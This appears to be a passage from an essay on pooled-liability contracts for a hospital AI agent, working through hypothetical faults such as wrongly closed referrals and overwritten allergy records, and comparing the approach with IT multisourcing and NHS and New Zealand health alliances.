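When the host merges two entries for the same patient, it marks the old one "inactive". The model provider then releases a new version of its model, which treats "inactive" patients as no longer needing care, and the agent starts closing their referrals. A nurse notices on the third day, after the agent has closed 1,800 referrals. The host used the label as its documentation describes, and the new model scored better than the old one on the provider's tests.

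Reopening the referrals costs €300,000 and extra weekend clinics cost €900,000. The parties share the €1.2 million, and the fund pays 60 patients €3,000 each for long delays. Under separate contracts, the hospital group would have to prove that a supplier had broken its promises. Even then, the exclusions would probably prevent it from recovering the cost of the extra clinics, leaving at most €300,000.

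A joint test of the new model on the host's records would have cost €60,000. If the chance of such a failure was one in ten, the test would have saved €120,000 on average. Under the shared contract, the model provider would pay €6,000 towards the test and expect to save €12,000, and the other parties would gain in the same proportion. Under separate contracts, the hospital group would want the test because it bears most of the loss, but it would need access to the new model before release and an explanation of the host's labels. Two well-drafted ordinary contracts could provide both. The shared contract mainly adds a reason for the suppliers' engineers to suggest the test themselves.

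The shared contract also makes it easier to halt the agent. Each day of closed referrals costs €400,000 and each day without the agent costs €30,000, so the project gains from a day's halt if the chance of a real fault is above 7.5 per cent. A supplier with a separate contract has little reason to halt the agent in that case if it has promised the hospitals uninterrupted service.

### A loss far above the cap

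Now suppose the agent overwrites the allergy entries in thousands of patient records. The hospitals close most clinics for over a week. The closures and restoring the records cost €14 million, and patients who received the wrong drugs have claims worth €6 million.

The suppliers lose their whole €1 million in fees, and the hospital group pays the other €13 million of the operating loss. The patients' fund covers €500,000 of the claims, and the parties share the remaining €5.5 million. The table compares what each party would pay in all three cases, excluding payments from the fund. The ranges for separate contracts depend on what the hospital group can prove.

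| Party | Contract | Small fault | Parts that fail together | Very large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Shared | €20,000 | €600,000 | €15.75m |
| | Separate | €0 | €0.9m to €1.2m | €14m to €20m |
| Agent-software firm | Shared | €10,000 | €300,000 | €1.88m |
| | Separate | €40,000 | €0 to €0.3m | €0 to €3m |
| Records host | Shared | €6,000 | €180,000 | €1.13m |
| | Separate | €0 | €0 to €0.3m | €0 to €2m |
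| Model provider | Shared | €4,000 | €120,000 | €0.75m |
| | Separate | €0 | €0 to €0.3m | €0 to €1m |

After the largest loss, the shared contract is not clearly better for the hospital group. If the group could prove that all three suppliers had broken their contracts, and the exclusions did not apply, it would recover €6 million by suing. Under the pool, it receives €3.75 million from the suppliers plus the €500,000 fund, without a lawsuit. A plainly careless firm also pays less under the pool. Either way, the hospital group must bear at least €14 million itself. It could try to insure against that loss, but many insurers now exclude AI.

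The pool also does little to prevent rare disasters. If the chance of this one is one in 1,000 each year, the model provider's expected loss from it is only €750 a year, which is too little for any company to change how it trains a model. But a provider with 1,000 similar contracts would save €750,000 a year on average by removing the fault, which might be enough to pay for the work.

### Would a model provider sign?

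A model provider depends little on any one customer, and negotiating this contract might cost it €300,000 in lawyers' and managers' time, more than the €200,000 fee it would receive.

IT suppliers have refused similar requests. *Injecting life back into SIAM*, a paper by the law firm Fieldfisher, describes a government department that wanted one company to coordinate its other IT suppliers. The department asked bidders to accept liability linked to the value of the entire project. The bidders would accept liability only up to a multiple of their own charges, which were much smaller, and all of them withdrew. Suppliers should be more willing to accept a shared contract that puts only their own fee at risk, plus a limited share of patients' claims.

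The best way to cover the cost of negotiation is to write one contract for many customers. If 40 hospital groups formed a pool for their sector, the model provider would negotiate once, at a cost of €7,500 per group, with about €40 million of yearly sales at stake. A tool provider could also write one contract for everyone who uses its platform. Each customer would lose some control over the terms, and careful hospitals would share losses with careless ones unless the pool set conditions for joining. An alternative is to reserve these contracts for very large deployments, but that would leave out small companies like PocketOS.

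If the model provider still refuses, the other three parties can form a pool without it. They would keep most of the benefit in the case of the missing pages, but they would be worse off in the case of the "inactive" label, because the provider would have no stake in testing its new model on the host's records.

The provider's testing costs are also hard to allocate. A €2 million safety test that serves 5,000 customers equally costs €400 per customer, but no one can tell from the accounts how much of it is attributable to one hospital group. The contract therefore reimburses only tests designed for the hospitals. The 40 groups could jointly order €400,000 of such tests for €10,000 each. General testing would remain underfunded, since a provider with a 10 per cent share in every pool would have to prevent €20 million of losses across them to recover the €2 million. This is the free-rider problem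 on a larger scale, though a provider also has other reasons to test, such as regulation and its reputation.

### Models that change and faults that spread

A building's design is mostly settled before construction ends, whereas an AI model may change several times during a three-year contract. Mayer Brown recommends that the customer and integrator jointly manage changes to models, instructions and permissions. Morgan Lewis describes "shadow-mode" operation, in which an agent runs alongside the real work without affecting it until its results are good enough. The shared contract could require a month of shadow-mode operation before any new model takes over, and six months' notice before the provider withdraws the old one. The provider might object to keeping old versions running for a few customers, which is another reason to prefer a large pool.

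A new model could also make the target inaccurate. If the model's published price halves, the project saves €500,000 without anyone's effort, and the suppliers would collect half of it unless the contract lowers the target automatically. If the new model needs more checking, the suppliers would be tempted to ask for a higher target, as Australian alliances may have done when costs rose. The simplest rule is to raise the target only for changes that the hospital group requests.

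The most serious obstacle is a fault that hits many pools at once. If the allergy-record fault reached 1,000 similar hospital groups, the model provider would owe €750 million, so it would probably insist on a limit on what it owes for any single fault. With a limit of €50 million, each pool would receive €50,000 from the provider instead of €750,000, so hospitals would have less protection against widespread faults.

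Releasing new models in stages would help more than any clause about money. If only 50 of the 1,000 pools received the new model in its first week, and one of them found the fault and warned the provider, the bill would be €37.5 million. A staged release would not catch a fault that takes months to appear, so the hospitals should also keep separate backups and be able to work without the agent.

### Rivals in the same pool

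Firms in a supply chain often compete with each other, as Anthropic and Anysphere do in coding agents. The hospital group's model provider might likewise plan its own hospital agent, and would then be very interested in the agent-software firm's open books. Competition law in Europe and the United States restricts how rivals share prices, costs and business plans, and a sector-wide pool might include several competing model providers.

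Only an independent auditor and the hospital group should therefore see the open books. The suppliers need to know that a model misreads "inactive", but they don't need each other's profit margins. In a sector pool, a neutral body could collect fault reports, remove commercial details and pass the rest on. This would be much easier to defend than a general exchange of data, though the firms would still need legal advice first. Scopism's *Designing contracts for SIAM* similarly warns that the company coordinating a customer's IT suppliers may compete with some of them, so their contracts need careful rules on confidentiality.

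Established suppliers could also use a pool to keep newcomers out. Clear conditions for joining, set by the customers, would reduce this danger.

### Fix first, discuss later

Companies that buy their networks, servers and software from different suppliers have long had a similar problem of divided responsibility. In *Tired of 'Not My Job' Outsourcers?* (Tennant, 2013), a consultant says that suppliers often look for ways to show that a fault is another team's responsibility. Their contracts do little to discourage this. According to Scopism, standard contracts rarely mention other suppliers except to excuse failures that somebody else caused.

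In an example from the law firm Fieldfisher, five suppliers each provide £100 million of a £500 million system. A fault by one may damage all five parts, but the liability cap lets the customer recover only a multiple of £100 million. The firm earns money by drafting agreements that oblige suppliers to collaborate, and has drafted many, but it now recommends replacing them with incentives that tie each supplier's success to the whole programme's.

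One such incentive is a shared bonus pot. *Implementing a successful multisourcing model* (Future of Sourcing, 2016), by a lawyer at DLA Piper, describes setting aside a percentage of every supplier's charges, which the customer may match. The money goes to suppliers that innovate or collaborate exceptionally well, including those with a "fix first, discuss later" mentality. The pot encourages a firm to repair a fault before the parties agree who will pay, but it does not determine who bears a large loss.

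Shared penalties are harder to agree on. Shawn Helms, a lawyer quoted by the trade publication CIO, drafts agreements that make the suppliers liable as a group for failures and leave them to divide the bill. He calls getting fierce competitors to accept identical terms a "herculean task". According to the article, most suppliers refuse extra liability in agreements about how they will work together. All these accounts come from advisers, who offer no figures on whether the clauses reduced failures.

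The best figures come from *How Formal Governance Affects Multisourcing Success* (Krancher, Oshri and colleagues, 2018), a survey of European customers about 189 arrangements that each involved several IT suppliers. Customers who set and monitored joint goals, such as a response time that depended on every supplier's software, reported better joint performance. A one standard deviation increase in this joint control went with an improvement of about 0.47 standard deviations in joint performance where the suppliers had a strong agreed procedure for settling conflicts, but only 0.09 where that procedure was weak.

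This supports having an incident board as well as shared money, because a joint target helps little if firms cannot settle who must do what. But the customers described their own contracts and rated their own results, so a satisfied customer may have given high marks to both. Joint goals also differ from pooled losses, and each supplier in the survey had a separate contract. The customer's understanding of how its systems fitted together predicted joint performance about as strongly as joint control did, so a hospital group should have its own engineers whatever contract it signs.

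### Alliances in English health care

Health services in England have tried the alliance model, using a template agreement that added shared goals and unanimous decisions to their ordinary two-party contracts. The agreement's official guide, NHS England's *New care models* (2017), covers cost sharing and a mechanism for risk and reward.

*Healthcare contracts and the allocation of financial risk* reports on three attempts to share financial risk, which Allen, Sanderson and colleagues followed between 2016 and 2018. The largest was an alliance for people over 65, covering about £200 million of services in its first year. Its members hoped to save 10 to 15 per cent but put off deciding how to share the risk, and after a year they still had not agreed. In another area, a local authority and two hospital trusts withdrew from a planned joint contract because nobody had properly measured the risk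 and they feared bearing too much of it.

The third was a £12 million alliance for people with severe mental health problems, whose members did share losses. As the members intended, patients moved from hospital beds to care in the community, which reduced the mental health trust's income. At the end of the first year, the trust and the local authority offset their overspends and underspends against each other. The two charities were exempt from this arrangement, although the contract made each liable for about 10 per cent of any penalty for missed targets. The penalties put only £140,000 at stake, just over 1 per cent of the contract's value, and interviewees said this was too little to affect performance much.

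The members credited their success to having worked together before. The other groups lacked reliable figures, and each organisation still had to meet its own financial targets, regardless of its partners' results. An AI firm's managers likewise answer to their own shareholders. *New models of contracting in the NHS* (2019), a longer report on the research, concludes that these contracts can strengthen cooperation but cannot overcome real conflicts of interest, and suggests that modest arrangements may be more practical. Local officials also worried about procurement rules that required competition, and a public hospital group choosing AI partners could have the same concern.

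Even in the unsuccessful alliances, members built trust and began to reorganise services without sharing any risk. But three cases and 24 interviews are a small basis for general conclusions, and Allen and colleagues studied money and cooperation, not patient safety.

### Compulsory alliances in New Zealand

From 2013, New Zealand required every district to have an alliance between its health board and the organisations that represent family doctors. The health board in Canterbury borrowed the idea from construction, and *Steps towards more integrated care in New Zealand* (2017), written from the perspective of family doctors, reports substantial benefits there. It credits the partners' willingness to take joint responsibility for problems, and notes that the Christchurch earthquakes added urgency by reducing the number of hospital beds.

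Most of the copies were weaker. Sharma and Jones (2025) write in *The New Zealand System Level Measures Programme* that most alliances existed only to meet the requirement. They had no budgets of their own but could draw on a flexible fund held by the health boards. Pharmacies and midwives outside the alliance could not use this money, which gave members a reason to keep others out. Short-term, competitive contracts also remained the usual arrangement, according to *How do Policy and Institutional Settings Shape Opportunities for Community-Based Primary Health* (2017).

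In 2016 the government gave the alliances six joint measures to improve, such as the number of days patients spent in hospital after emergencies. It chose measures that no single organisation could improve alone, which would be sensible in an AI contract too. One evaluation, *New Zealand's Integration-Based Policy for Driving Local Health System Improvement* (2021), used interviews with 50 managers and clinicians. It found that districts did well if their organisations already trusted one another, but found little evidence that the programme had created trust. A second evaluation, written by Sharma, reached a similar conclusion. She and Jones had led the programme, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failings. They do blame a lack of support from senior officials, and perhaps had some reason to.

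The government later turned the programme into a public test of each health board's performance, and the family doctors' leaders objected. Sharma and Jones conclude that the same measures cannot be used both to learn and to hold organisations to account. For the hospital group's agent, this is another reason to keep fault reports separate from pay.

A law or industry standard that forced AI firms into pools would probably produce many contracts that firms signed but didn't follow. The hospital group could begin with ordinary contracts and spend a year sharing logs, running joint tests and using the incident board. The parties would then have figures on how often the agent failed before they agreed how to share losses, and the group would know which suppliers had admitted their mistakes.
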